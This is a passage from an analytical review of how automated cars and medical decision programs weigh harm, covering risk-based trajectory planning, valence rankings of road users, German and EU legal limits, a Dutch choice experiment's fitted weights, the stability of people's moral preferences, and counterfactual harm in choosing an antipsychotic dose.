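The planner checks trajectories against the maximum acceptable risk before it compares their costs. If overtaking a group of cyclists would exceed this limit, the car stays behind them, no matter how much time passing would save. If every trajectory exceeds the limit, the planner chooses among trajectories at a lower level of validity and counts only the risk cost, ignoring time and comfort.

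The limit is therefore weaker than a hard constraint, because the planner may exceed it if no trajectory meets it, but never to save time. This fallback ensures that the car always has an option, whereas the ONERA model could leave its drone without one.

The planner adds up the risks from several possible collisions only for its own car, because it has too little information to do so for other road users. A pedestrian surrounded by ten automated cars could therefore face ten separate risks, each below the limit.

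### Tests in simulation

Geisslinger and colleagues compared three planners in 2,000 simulated scenarios on city streets, country roads and motorways in regions such as the United States, Europe and China. Some scenarios came from recorded traffic, and others were handcrafted to be dangerous. The "selfish" planner minimised only the risk to its own car, and the "standard" planner ignored risk.

Most risks were close to zero, so the researchers examined the 100 highest values for each group of road users. The car bore about as much risk under the ethical planner as under the selfish one, but the risks to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists, were clearly lower under the ethical planner. Pedestrians and cyclists still bore more risk than the car, because a collision injures them more severely.

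The simulated accidents gave weaker support, because the ethical and selfish planners caused similar total harm to road users outside the car. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents. They show these results in charts and don't give numbers for the differences in the text.

The simulated road users followed fixed paths whatever the car did. The tests therefore cannot show how people would respond to such a car, for example by cutting in front of it because it is cautious. For the same reason, the researchers left the responsibility term out of the evaluation. They also measured risk with the planner's own formulas, so a mistake in the severity estimate would not have shown up.

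Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, reused the severity formula and the terms for total risk, equality and worst harm, but not the responsibility term. They applied these to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to drive by trial and error. The program earns rewards for making progress and must keep its expected total ethical cost below a limit. They trained it in simulation on 1,300 traffic scenarios recorded by Waymo, a self-driving car company, and tested it on 75 others. The table gives the average risks for the strictest and loosest limits. The selfish version counted only the risk to its own car.

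| Version | Cost limit | Risk to the car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ethical cost | none | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Selfish | 0.6 | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Ethical | 0.6 | 0.029 | 0.071 |
| Selfish | 1.0 | 0.025 | 0.119 |
| Ethical | 1.0 | 0.031 | 0.099 |

Li and Okhrin conclude that protecting others also makes the car itself safer. That holds at the strict limit, but at the loose limit the selfish version was safer for the car. The results also varied widely between scenarios. The lowest risk to others, for example, was 0.071 with a spread of ±0.074. Training with the ethical cost did not always reduce the risk to others. At a limit of 0.6, a simpler learning program without a memory of past moments imposed more risk on others when they trained it with the ethical cost (0.213) than with the selfish one (0.158).

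The reward function contains further value judgements. It deducts 10 points for hitting a vehicle, 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, and 15 for leaving the road. It therefore penalises driving onto an empty verge as heavily as hitting a pedestrian, although the ethical cost counts the danger to the pedestrian separately.

### Ranking road users openly

The Munich planner applies the same formula to everyone. *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) proposes an alternative, *ethical valence theory*, in which designers openly rank road users. Every road user has a claim to safety, which is stronger the more severely a collision would injure them. Each also has a *valence*, a rank that represents how acceptable society would find it for the car to favour their claim. A decision rule called a *moral profile* combines the claim and the valence.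 The researchers describe their work as a "what if" study and do not recommend particular settings.

Their example ranks children on foot first, followed by elderly pedestrians, child passengers, elderly passengers, adult pedestrians and adult passengers. They then compare two profiles:

- *Risk-averse altruism* protects the highest-ranked road user as long as the risk to the car's own passengers is not severe.
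- *Threshold egoism* protects the car's passengers as long as the risk to anyone ranked higher is not severe.

In the test case, an automated car carrying a child and two adults must hit a child on foot, a wall, or another car with a child and an elderly person inside.

| Speed of the automated car | Risk-averse altruism | Threshold egoism |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | hits the child | hits the wall |
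| 7.5 m/s (27 km/h) | hits the wall | hits the child |

At the higher speed, the car with the altruistic profile hits the child because hitting either the wall or the other car would put its own passengers at severe risk. At the lower speed, the car with the egoistic profile hits the child because the impact speed of 5.6 metres per second is below the researchers' threshold of 6.9 for severe harm to a pedestrian. The profiles' names therefore don't reliably indicate how the car will behave, and a small difference in speed near a threshold can reverse the decision. A weighted sum would change more gradually, but it would also switch from one victim to another at some point.

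*Automated Driving Without Ethics* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2023) extends the valences to ordinary driving, where they weight the cost of coming close to each road user. The car would stay farther from someone with a high rank. This brings the theory closer to the Munich planner, but the ranking remains a separate, visible set of numbers.

The Munich formulas also favour some people over others, though less openly. In a collision, the occupants of a heavy vehicle undergo a smaller change in speed, so their estimated harm is less severe. The responsibility term then further reduces the weight given to their risk because of the vehicle's mass. Both effects lead the planner to put less weight on endangering them than on endangering the occupants of a small car. There are reasons for each effect, but a public debate about the planner should address the two combined.

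Counting protection in this way can also create bad incentives. Evans and colleagues cite Noah Goodall's example of a car that has to hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. Hitting the rider with the helmet causes less harm but penalises people for protecting themselves, while hitting the other rider appears to punish breaking the law with injury or death.

### Choices that the law removes

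Germany's ethics commission on automated driving ruled out part of this ranking in 2017. Evans and colleagues quote its ban on "any distinction based on personal features (age, gender, physical or mental constitution)", and accept that their theory may conflict with such rules. The commission also opposed offsetting victims against one another, but allowed general programming that reduces the number of injuries. It said that people who had no part in creating the risk must not be sacrificed. One version of Evans and colleagues' theory includes a similar restriction, which forbids the car from swerving onto the pavement.

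The commission's rules were recommendations, but Germany's 2021 act on autonomous driving turned some of them into law. When harm is unavoidable, the act requires the vehicle's accident-avoidance system to give human life the highest priority. If it cannot avoid endangering one person or another, it may not weigh their lives by personal characteristics.

A ban on discrimination can move harm to other people unless designers also revise the decision rule. In the case at 54 km/h, a car following threshold egoism hits the wall partly because the child and the elderly person in the other car together rank above its own passengers. Without age in the valence ranking, they no longer do, and the car would hit the other car instead, since this causes its own passengers less expected harm than the wall (7.0 against 12.6 on the researchers' scale).

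The Munich planner satisfies that ban because it uses no personal characteristics. It is less clear whether the planner offsets victims. Adding up small risks to many people looks like the general programming that the commission allowed, but as a crash becomes nearly certain, the same sum compares one identifiable person with another.

Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues (2020) address this problem in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, a non-binding expert report for the European Commission. They treat dilemmas as a limit case of risk management because it is hard to say when a dilemma begins. By default, they consider a car's behaviour in a dilemma acceptable if the car followed the report's principles throughout the events leading to the crash and no reasonable earlier action would have prevented the dilemma. They also warn that it may be wrong to let a car actively decide to hit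 a specific individual. This is a good reason to judge the whole drive and not just the last second before a crash, but a planner that minimises a cost function will still select someone to hit in that second.

The EU report restricts several exchanges that a weighted sum would otherwise allow:

- Each new model or update must cause no more physical harm than a suitable benchmark for conventional driving, and no category of road user may be worse off. Less congestion or pollution cannot compensate for more injuries.
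- A car may break a traffic rule for the sake of safety, for instance by mounting a kerb to let an emergency vehicle pass. Comfort and efficiency are not acceptable reasons.
- Cars may give extra protection to groups that suffer disproportionate harm for the time they spend on the road, provided that this does not increase the total harm to another group.

The rule on traffic offences offers a partial answer to the problem of the car and the ambulance. Designers could allow the planner to commit an offence for the sake of safety but not to save time, a distinction that a single finite weight for legality cannot represent. The statutory priority for human life raises a similar difficulty, because a planner that accepts any risk to life in exchange for speed does not treat life as an absolute priority. This conflict between weighted totals and absolute priorities also arises outside driving.

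The report also defines equality differently from the Munich planner. J_E compares the risks to people near the car at one moment, whereas Bonnefon and colleagues compare injuries over time across categories of road users. A planner could equalise risk in every scene and still leave cyclists with far more injuries per hour than motorists. And when it raises a motorist's risk without helping the cyclist, as in the example above, it may breach the condition that other groups should not suffer more harm.

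Germany bans age as a criterion for choosing between people in an unavoidable accident, but the EU report allows a car to slow down near young children because their movements are less predictable. Evans and colleagues point out that age also affects how badly a collision injures someone. The Munich planner leaves age out of its severity estimate, which avoids valuing people by age but probably underestimates the danger to elderly pedestrians.

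### Who should set the weights and the limit

Geisslinger and colleagues do not propose final values for the weights or the maximum acceptable risk. They want a social consensus among all road users and plan to study users' preferences first. They also suggest that different countries, cultures or even individuals may prefer different settings.

Individual choice is the hardest of these to defend. Geisslinger and colleagues note that passengers have an incentive to ride in cars that protect them regardless of the harm to others, while the people outside would bear the added risk without having any say. Manufacturers also have a conflict of interest. Owners could reasonably choose how much comfort they want, but a public authority should set the risk limit and the permitted range of the other weights.

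Geisslinger and colleagues suggest the safety of human drivers as a first indication of where to set the limit, though the public may demand that machines be much safer. Authorities already make implicit choices about acceptable risk when they set speed limits. But a limit per trajectory, like a limit per strike, does not cap the total harm. If every manoeuvre carried a 1 in 100,000 risk of serious injury, a million manoeuvres would still cause about ten serious injuries. The authority would therefore have to decide how many injuries are acceptable over a year's traffic, work back to a limit for each manoeuvre and check the result against actual accidents.

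German law gives little guidance on what the risk limit should be. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*, found that the German regulation on autonomous vehicles sometimes assumes a complete absence of risk and sometimes only the absence of unreasonable risk. A limit above zero makes sense only under the second reading. UN and EU rules consistently use that reading, but a regulator still has to decide what risk is unreasonable.

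The weights are harder to discuss in public because they have no meaning outside the formula. Most people could not say whether w_E should be 0.1 or 0.3 times w_B, but they could more easily say whether they would raise two people's risks from 1% to 2.4% to reduce a third person's from 4% to 2.4%. Anyone who would accept that exchange gives equality more than 0.2 times the weight of total risk, so researchers can derive weights from the public's answers to such questions.

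## Weights from a choice experiment: the Dutch goal function for automated vehicles

Researchers in the Netherlands have derived a full set of weights from questions of this kind. In *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) asked 89 people, mostly students, to choose between possible actions of an automated car, and fitted a goal function to the answers. Two of the four researchers also worked on the Dutch defence proposal, and the function follows that proposal's framework, augmented utilitarianism, which scores acts as well as outcomes. The work was motivated partly by practical concerns, and Gros (2024) mentions robotaxis that drove into wet concrete or did not make room for emergency vehicles.

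The best-known earlier attempt to ask the public is the Moral Machine, a large online experiment that Awad and colleagues published in 2018. Participants chose between two outcomes of an unavoidable crash, which could differ in the number of people killed and in their age, gender and social status. Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025), in *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, object that these choices don't show why people made them. Someone who spares a child may do so because a child is less able to jump aside, or because a child has lived fewer years. Designers need to know which reason it was, because only the first also applies to a wheelchair user.

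### Choosing the attributes

Gros and her colleagues therefore started from a list of possible reasons, mostly taken from biomedical ethics, where doctors also have to decide whom to save when they cannot save everyone. They then showed 100 people recruited on campus a set of traffic scenes, some critical (harm was likely) and some non-critical. The participants rated the relevance of each attribute from 1 to 5. The table gives the average ratings for eight of the ten attributes.

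| Attribute | Critical | Non-critical |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 4.61 | 3.91 |
| Psychological harm | 3.69 | 2.81 |
| Perceived vulnerability, such as a disability | 3.55 | 3.27 |
| Moral responsibility of the victim for the danger | 3.11 | 2.89 |
| Fair innings | 3.08 | 2.59 |
| Legality of the car's action | 2.42 | 3.07 |
| Damage to the car | 2.01 | 3.80 |
| Social status | 1.86 | 1.63 |

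*Fair innings* is the idea that everyone is entitled to a certain span of life, which gives younger people the stronger claim. Social status came last in this study but fifth in the Moral Machine. Gros and colleagues suggest that their students were more progressive, that Europeans and North Americans differ, and that a choice between only two outcomes may not reflect what people really want.

For the choice experiment, the researchers kept physical harm, psychological harm, moral responsibility, fair innings and legality, and added environmental harm, which participants had suggested. They describe the first five as the attributes that people consistently ranked as most relevant. But they left out perceived vulnerability, which scored higher than moral responsibility, fair innings and legality in both kinds of scene. A function without it cannot give extra protection to a blind pedestrian.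 In the relevance study, they rightly wrote that the choice of attributes ultimately belongs to the legislator, but any legislator who adopted these weights would also leave out vulnerability.

The way researchers present a scene also affects the ratings. In *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) showed drawings to 103 people and 3D animations of the same scenes to 101 others. Both groups also received a written description. In non-critical scenes, the relevance rating for damage to the car was about 3.8 with drawings and 3.1 with animations. In critical scenes, the rating for the victim's moral responsibility was 3.12 with drawings and 3.55 with animations. People who watched animations were less likely to recognise a non-critical scene as non-critical (50% compared with 60%). The researchers tested the two groups about a year apart, and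 the animations added colour, depth and movement at once, so it is unclear what caused the differences.

Gros (2026) brings this work together in the doctoral thesis *Towards Societally Aligned Decision-Making for Automated Vehicles*, and concludes from experiments with text, images and 3D video that immersive formats promote outcome-oriented reasoning. The choice experiment used only text, because six attributes at once are hard to show in a picture. If the format matters as much as Gros suggests, whoever designs the questionnaire has some influence over the weights.

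### From choices to weights

*Discrete choice modelling* infers what people value from the options they choose. That makes it a sensible method to use after TNO's triage experiment, in which participants' stated values did not predict their decisions.

Each of the six attributes has four levels. Physical harm, for example, can be none, a minor injury, a severe injury or death. Each participant saw 24 scenarios from a pool of 30. In each one, they chose action A, action B or no action by the car.

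The *multinomial logit model* gives every level its own weight, called a coefficient. The utility U of an action is the sum of the coefficients of its levels. The probability that a participant chooses A is:

P(A) = e^U(A) / (e^U(A) + e^U(B) + e^U(0))

Here U(0) is a constant for the third option. Without that option, the probability depends only on the difference between U(A) and U(B). If they are equal, the model predicts that 50% of people choose A. It predicts 73% if U(A) is one point higher and 88% if U(A) is two points higher. A program searches for the coefficients that make the participants' answers most probable.

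Each level has its own coefficient, so the researchers don't have to assume, for example, that a severe traffic violation is three times as bad as a minor one. They still assume that the attributes' effects add together and that one set of coefficients can represent everyone.

### A function with two stages

The car first compares only the physical harm of the two actions. No harm and minor injury form a low group, and severe injury and death form a high group. If the actions are in different groups, the car takes the one in the low group, whatever the other attributes are. The car uses the coefficients to choose only when both actions are in the same group, with one set for the low group and another for the high group.

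The first stage is a strict form of subsidiarity for physical harm, since no traffic rule can justify a severe injury if another action would cause only a minor one. The experiment did not test this stage, because Gros and colleagues expected physical harm to settle every choice between the groups and never asked participants to make one. They based the stage on behaviour in a pilot study, and the pilot they describe had ten participants.

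The levels also leave out probabilities and the number of victims. Participants asked for information about uncertainty, and Gros and colleagues reply that the car would take uncertainty into account when estimating the attributes. The car would still need a threshold at which a risk of severe injury puts an action in the high group. With a threshold of 5%, it would always choose an action that is certain to break somebody's finger over one with a 6% chance of a severe injury. If that chance were 4%, the choice would depend on the weights. Gros and colleagues recognise that such thresholds create grey zones.

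These are the published coefficients for the high group:

| Attribute | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | not used | not used | severe injury: 0.45 | death: −0.70 |
| Psychological harm | not used | not used | moderate distress: −0.99 | severe trauma: −1.54 |
| Victim's responsibility | full: 0 | partial: −1.40 | none: −1.89 | pushed: −1.47 |
| Fair innings | over 80: 0 | 50–70: −0.33 | 20–49: −1.77 | child: −1.30 |
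| Legality | legal: 0 | minor infraction: −1.71 | moderate infraction: −1.24 | severe violation: −1.87 |
| Environmental harm | minimal: 0 | low: 0.49 | moderate: −0.41 | high: −0.60 |

Suppose a car has two options, both with minimal environmental harm. Option A severely injures a blameless adult aged 20 to 49. Option B requires the car to run a red light and kills a person over 80 who ran into the road without looking.

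| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 0.45 | −0.70 |
| Psychological harm | −0.99 (moderate) | −1.54 (severe) |
| Victim's responsibility | −1.89 | 0 |
| Fair innings | −1.77 | 0 |
| Legality | 0 | −1.87 |
| Total | −4.20 | −4.11 |

The function narrowly selects B, so the car commits a severe violation and kills someone to avoid an injury. The first stage does not prevent this because severe injury and death are in the same group. The death, the worse trauma and the violation count 3.57 points against B, but the other victim's innocence and age count 3.66 against A. The model predicts that only about 52% of people would choose B, but a car with this function would always choose it.

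The totals omit the constants that the model assigns to the first and second action on the participant's screen. These differ by 0.29, which is more than the gap between A and B, so including them would make the outcome depend on which action came first. Gros and colleagues found no significant preference for either position, and screen position is irrelevant to a car's decision.

If the victim in option A is a child, A's total rises to −3.73 and the function selects A. The car would therefore kill the older person to spare a 30-year-old a severe injury but not to spare a child the same injury, which few people would endorse.

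Other attributes can also outweigh physical harm in the low group, where no injury scores 1.09 and a minor injury scores −0.03. An action that injures nobody but involves a severe violation and high environmental damage scores 1.09 − 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.90. A legal action that causes a small fracture and minimal environmental damage scores −0.03 + 0.02 − 0.34 = −0.35. If nothing else differs, the car takes the second action because it scores higher. The environmental attribute includes cracked roads and toppled light poles, whereas the Munich planner's severity estimate leaves out property damage.

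None of the six attributes represents the purpose of the journey, so the function leaves out an important part of proportionality. In the study of drawings and animations, Gros and colleagues had reminded participants that the car will never move if arrival time never matters. Without arrival time, the function can rank harms against each other but cannot test whether reaching the destination justifies any of them.

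### What may explain the odd coefficients

The coefficient for severe injury is positive probably because of how the levels were coded, not because people wanted somebody to get hurt. Every action in a critical scenario caused either a severe injury or a death, so the participants' choices show only that death is 1.15 points worse than severe injury, not how either compares with being unharmed. Adding the same amount to both coefficients would leave every choice between A and B unchanged.

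Coding does not explain the order of the levels within an attribute. A minor infraction, such as briefly crossing into a bus lane, carries a penalty of 1.71 points, while a moderate one, such as speeding by 10–20 km/h in a residential area, carries a penalty of 1.24. This difference of 0.47 is the same whichever level is set to zero. Coding also does not explain why harming an adult carries a higher penalty than harming a child, or why low environmental damage scores better than minimal damage. Gros and colleagues do not test whether these differences are larger than chance would produce. In the low group, the penalties for breaking the law rise with the severity of the violation, which makes it less likely that people actually object more to briefly entering a bus lane than to speeding.

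A likelier cause is that only 12 of the 30 scenarios were critical. The participants' choices between A and B give 12 proportions, one for each critical scenario, but fitting the critical model means estimating 14 differences between levels, so these choices alone cannot determine the weights. The remaining information comes from how often participants chose the third option, which they did in only 3.4% of all answers.

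The strong correlations between coefficients point to the same weakness. In absolute value, 13 pairs in the critical model and 30 in the non-critical model had correlations above 0.8. If severe trauma mostly appears alongside certain other levels, we cannot tell from the data which of them people objected to. Correlations between estimates mainly reflect how the experiment combined the levels, so they are poor evidence of how people think, although Gros and colleagues partly interpret them as links in the participants' moral thinking.

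### How well the function represents the participants

To reduce the correlations, Gros and colleagues dropped or merged coefficients until about 14 remained in each model. These smaller models correctly predicted 63.8% of the choices between A and B, compared with 50% for guessing. This figure does not validate the published coefficients in the table above, which come from the larger models. Each round of testing held out a fifth of the answers. If the split was random, the held-out answers were about scenarios already in the training data, which makes them easier to predict than choices in a new situation.

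Gros and colleagues also report a strong statistical fit, with a rho-squared of 0.43 for the critical model. A score of 0 means the model does no better than treating all three options as equally likely. Hardly anyone took the third option, so a model that gave it its small observed share and split the rest evenly between A and B would already score about 0.26.

Agreement among the participants was low. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.29, below the usual minimum of 0.67 for even tentative conclusions. If we ignore the third option, an alpha of 0.29 means that two randomly chosen participants gave the same answer to a scenario nearly 65% of the time. A function that makes the same choice for everyone could then match at most about 77% of their answers. More data could bring the accuracy closer to that limit but would not reduce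 the disagreement that sets it.

Gros and colleagues argue that this reflects legitimate differences in values and should be visible to those who design the function. They suggest looking for groups whose members agree more with each other and giving each group its own function. That would describe the public better, but a car can follow only one function at a time, so somebody would still have to choose one group's function or combine them.

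When asked whether the six attributes completely define the decision, 19% of participants said yes, 48% said maybe and 33% said no. Participants suggested adding several attributes that the researchers had removed for simplicity, such as damage to the car. Some wanted to include harm to the car's occupants, which Gros and colleagues regard as part of physical harm.

The sample also included few people who mainly travelled by car (8%), while 55% mainly walked or cycled. People who drive every day might give a different weight to a pedestrian's responsibility, for example, but the experiment cannot show whether they do.

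### Whether people repeat their own choices

Fixing weights in advance assumes that people's choices are stable over time. Gros and colleagues included a repeated scenario to check consistency but do not report how often participants gave the same answer to it. They report that participants switched between options in 55.8% of consecutive choices, and regard this as a sign of engagement. Someone answering at random would also switch about half the time, so the figure rules out participants always picking the same side but not answering at random. The researchers removed two participants based on attention checks. Some of the remaining participants said that they might answer differently if they saw a scenario again.

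Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues provide better evidence in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024). They asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the 60 comparisons in each session were repeats, with the patients and their features in a different order. In controversial cases, people gave their own less frequent answer about 10–18% of the time, compared with about 40% for someone who always chose at random. The two studies were small, with 19 and 52 people in the analysis, and individuals varied widely.

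Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the test with 404 people over three to five sessions and found average instability rates of 6–20%. The rate was lowest when seven of the eight features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and higher when the features were evenly divided. People's answers were also less stable if they used more features or took longer to answer. Unstable answers are therefore most common in close cases, where a goal function's output depends most on the exact weights.

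The consequences depend on why people change their answers. Random slips would mostly shrink all the coefficients together, leaving the ranking of most options intact, whereas a change of mind would alter the ratios between them. Keswani and colleagues found evidence of both. Some participants came to rely on fewer features over time, while others seemed to vary without any pattern. Models fitted to separate sessions also agreed less the further apart the sessions were. The researchers ask whether an AI system should follow the earlier preference, the later one, an average or none of them, and conclude that it depends on whether the change is arbitrary or reflects new values. It is often impossible to tell which from the choices alone.

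Faiciuc (2025), in *Stability and Shift in Repeated Moral Judgments*, gave 179 people a version of the bridge dilemma several times, raising and then lowering the number of lives saved. Most were consistent, but 24.6% changed their judgement at some threshold or gave answers that depended on the order of the questions. A goal function built from one pass through such questions could therefore reflect the order in which they happened to be asked. Randomising the order, as Gros and colleagues did, spreads this effect over the sample but does not reveal which answer a person would stand by.

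Asking people to reconsider their answers may help. *Fallible but improvable* (2026) tests whether people judge morally equivalent cases more consistently when they can reconsider them separately, side by side, or side by side after a prompt to check their own consistency. It concludes that repeated evaluation reduces inconsistency. Designers could show participants what their answers imply before fixing any weights. In the example above, they could ask whether a 30-year-old should really receive more protection than a child. Consistent answers can still be wrong, but this step would catch choices that people themselves would take back.

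### Whether the public should set the weights at all

The case for asking the public is that automated cars put everyone at risk, including people who will never buy one. If the public isn't asked, engineers or manufacturers will set the weights with less scrutiny. Gros and colleagues compare their approach to democratic politics, which also works despite lasting disagreement about values.

The main objection is that a majority can prefer something unjust. Aliman and Kester call augmented utilitarianism non-normative, so the framework itself does not rule this out. Boerstler and colleagues cite a related criticism by Rogowski and John, who argue that common ways of combining preferences about health care may not produce equitable or socially valuable outcomes.

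Age is a good test of this objection. Fair innings has some of the largest coefficients in the critical model, although participants often called it ethically problematic and only 10% wanted cars always to consider it. German law forbids weighing lives by age when an accident is unavoidable. Without the age coefficient, option A's total in the example improves from −4.20 to −2.43, and the car injures the younger person instead of killing the older one, so nobody dies. No participant was older than 54, so the people the function protects least had no part in setting the age weight.

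Defenders of the method can rightly reply that, in principle, the law should overrule the public here and designers can remove age. Removing it is difficult in practice, because the participants knew the victims' ages when they made every other trade-off, and the remaining coefficients might have been different without that information. Other attributes can also reintroduce personal features. In the relevance study, people linked psychological harm to family status, because the death of someone with a family would distress more people. A car that estimated this harm would have to guess who has children. Designers would need to remove the banned features before the experiment and define the remaining attributes so that the car cannot infer those features.

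Values can also come from experts. *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) uses interviews with experts about everyday situations, such as overtaking a cyclist. Its framework puts safety first and lets a car depart from the letter of the law when following it would undermine key values. These priorities are easier to defend in public than a coefficient of −1.77, but they don't specify how much delay or discomfort a small gain in safety justifies. Experts may disagree about that too, as the experts who judged military proportionality did.

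Gros and colleagues respond to such concerns by treating the function as a first version, which they will revise through the socio-technological feedback loop. Their next step is to show people simulations of the car's decisions and the reasons for them. If participants consistently reject decisions about responsibility or legality, the researchers may add attributes, allow attributes to interact or change the form of the function. Other countries could run their own experiments and obtain different weights.

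This answers the statistical problems well, because a panel that saw a car protect an adult more than a child would probably notice. It answers the objection about justice less well, because a panel of young adults might approve of sacrificing the old, and more feedback would then reinforce the bias. Protection against that bias has to come from the governance loop, in which lawmakers set limits that public preference cannot override. If lawmakers set the limits first, researchers can restrict their questions to trade-offs that a car may lawfully make, whereas waiting until the weights exist means removing values from a function whose coefficients were estimated together.

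## Harm measured against what would otherwise have happened: choosing a drug dose

The goal functions for cars score an action by what happens to people, not by what would have happened to them otherwise. In medicine that difference matters a great deal, because some patients recover without treatment and others die despite it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, illustrate this with two treatments for a disease that kills half of all untreated patients:

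- Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%.
- Treatment 2 cures 80% of patients and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction.

Half of the patients whom treatment 1 doesn't affect survive anyway, so its survival rate is 60% + 20% = 80%. Treatment 2 has the same survival rate, so a program that compares only these rates cannot choose between them. According to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically favour treatment 1. Everyone who dies after treatment 1 would also have died without it, so it harms nobody. Of the 20% whom treatment 2 kills, half would have recovered untreated, so it harms 10% of all patients. The 10% figure assumes that the allergy is equally common among patients who would have recovered and patients who would not.

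### From a causal model to a measure of harm

Calculating the 10% requires a *structural causal model*, which consists of variables, functions by which some variables determine others, and probabilities for unobserved background factors. Here the background factors are three traits of a patient: whether they would recover untreated (50% would), whether they are resistant to treatment 1 (40%) and whether they are allergic to treatment 2 (20%). Once these traits are fixed, the model gives exactly one outcome for each treatment. The program can therefore calculate a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same patient under a different action, by keeping the traits and changing the treatment.

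Richens and colleagues measure harm against a *default action*, written ā, which in this example is giving no treatment. The expected harm *h* and expected benefit *b* of an action *a* are:

h(a) = E[max(0, U(ā) − U(a))]

b(a) = E[max(0, U(a) − U(ā))]

U(a) is how well off a patient is after the action, and U(ā) is how well off the same patient would have been under the default. The function max(0, …) replaces negative differences with zero, so a gain to one patient cannot cancel a loss to another. Subtracting harm from benefit gives the ordinary gain in expected utility over the default:

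| | Benefit | Harm | Gain in survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

A program that maximises expected utility sees only the last column. To make it averse to harm, Richens and colleagues replace the utility with a *harm-penalised utility*:

V = U − λ·h

The number λ is the *harm aversion*. If λ is 0, the program maximises ordinary utility. If λ is above 0, an action beats the default only when b exceeds (1 + λ)·h, and treatment 1 always scores higher than treatment 2. Treatment 2's benefit is four times its harm, so if it is the only treatment available, the program uses it as long as λ is below 3.

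This penalty enforces a version of subsidiarity. Richens and colleagues call an action *strictly harmful* if another action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm, and they prove that a program maximising V never takes such an action when λ is positive.

It covers less of proportionality, because λ makes the test stricter but doesn't set how much the aim is worth. With λ = 1, the harm may be at most half the benefit, which is as strict as setting *k* to ½ in the rule for attacks. But the ratio only makes sense when harm and benefit are in the same unit, as they are in this example, where both are lives. If a drug relieved pain and occasionally caused blindness, someone would have to decide how to weigh one against the other and build that into U before λ could apply.

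A ratio also sets no upper limit on harm. In another example from Richens and colleagues, an AI assistant manages an investment for Alice, with an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. The assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10, or cancel the investment. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the trade, however strong the penalty, because losses the assistant causes and losses the market would have caused anyway both count towards variance. An assistant that penalises harm makes the trade only if λ is about 12 or more. Below that, it multiplies the investment by 20, which turns a loss of $100 into a loss of $2,000. Designers who want to rule out such losses need a hard constraint as well.

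### What a score based on outcomes cannot do

Richens and colleagues also prove a theorem about *factual* objectives, which are scores that depend only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome. The theorem applies if, in some situation, the default and two other actions overlap in value, so that the best possible outcome of each is better than the worst possible outcome of the others. Then, for every factual objective, there is a change in how actions lead to outcomes after which a program that maximises the objective may take a strictly harmful action. Retraining the program after the change does not remove this possibility if the objective stays the same.

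Suppose a third treatment also saves 80% of patients and harms 10%. In one population, everyone allergic to treatment 2 would have died anyway, so treatment 2 harms nobody. In another, everyone allergic to it would otherwise have recovered, so it harms 20%. Treatment 2 is therefore less harmful than treatment 3 in the first population and more harmful in the second. But a factual objective must rank the two treatments the same way in both populations, because the survival rates are the same.

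Aliman and Kester's function U(s, a, s′) is also a factual objective. It can score a death by shooting differently from a death in a landslide, but it cannot reflect whether the victim would have died anyway unless the description of the state before the action includes that information. The theorem also covers rewards learned from human feedback. If raters penalise deaths after treatment 2, the penalty may correct the ranking for the population they know but make it wrong for another.

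The theorem shows that a harmful change exists, but it doesn't show that the change is likely. An action also counts as strictly harmful however small the avoidable harm is. The theorem is a good reason to doubt that outcome scores are safe everywhere, but designers can't use it to estimate how much harm to expect from using an outcome score.

### The drug-dose study

To see how much harm aversion changes a decision, Richens and colleagues applied it to the daily dose of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They took a dose-response model from a published meta-analysis of randomised trials. It predicts the improvement *y* on a standard scale of psychotic symptoms from the dose *a* in milligrams:

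y = θ₁·a + θ₂·f(a) + ε

The curve f(a) makes the improvement level off and then decline at high doses, and ε is random noise. The coefficients θ₁ and θ₂ vary around an average, so a few patients do worse on the drug than they would without it. The default action is a dose of zero.

The average improvement is greatest at 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100, the best dose falls to 17.3 mg. Richens and colleagues also report that lowering the dose below 19.3 mg can halve the expected harm while reducing the average improvement by 0.2%, or cut the harm by 90% while reducing the improvement by 2%.

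These percentages make the harm look larger than it is. With the published parameters, a dose of 19.3 mg gives an average improvement of 10.4 points and an expected harm of about 0.005 points. Cutting that harm by 90% requires lowering the dose to about 16.3 mg. This removes less than 0.005 points of harm and reduces the average improvement by about 0.2 points, which is worthwhile only if λ is above roughly 44. Richens and colleagues defend a large λ by arguing that medicine requires a high ratio of benefit to harm, but at 19.3 mg the benefit is already about 2,000 times the harm. The program chooses a lower dose at λ = 100 because it also compares doses with each other, and the last 2 mg of the 19.3 mg dose add only just over 20 times as much benefit as harm.

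The study is a calculation, and nobody treated patients with the doses it recommends. It counts only symptoms, so a side effect that leaves the symptom score unchanged is not a harm in this model. It also assumes that a patient's noise term ε would be the same with and without the drug. If it differed, more patients would be worse off than without treatment, and the expected harm would be larger. Varying coefficients in a meta-analysis usually describe differences between trials, so treating them as differences between patients needs separate justification.

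### A rival definition

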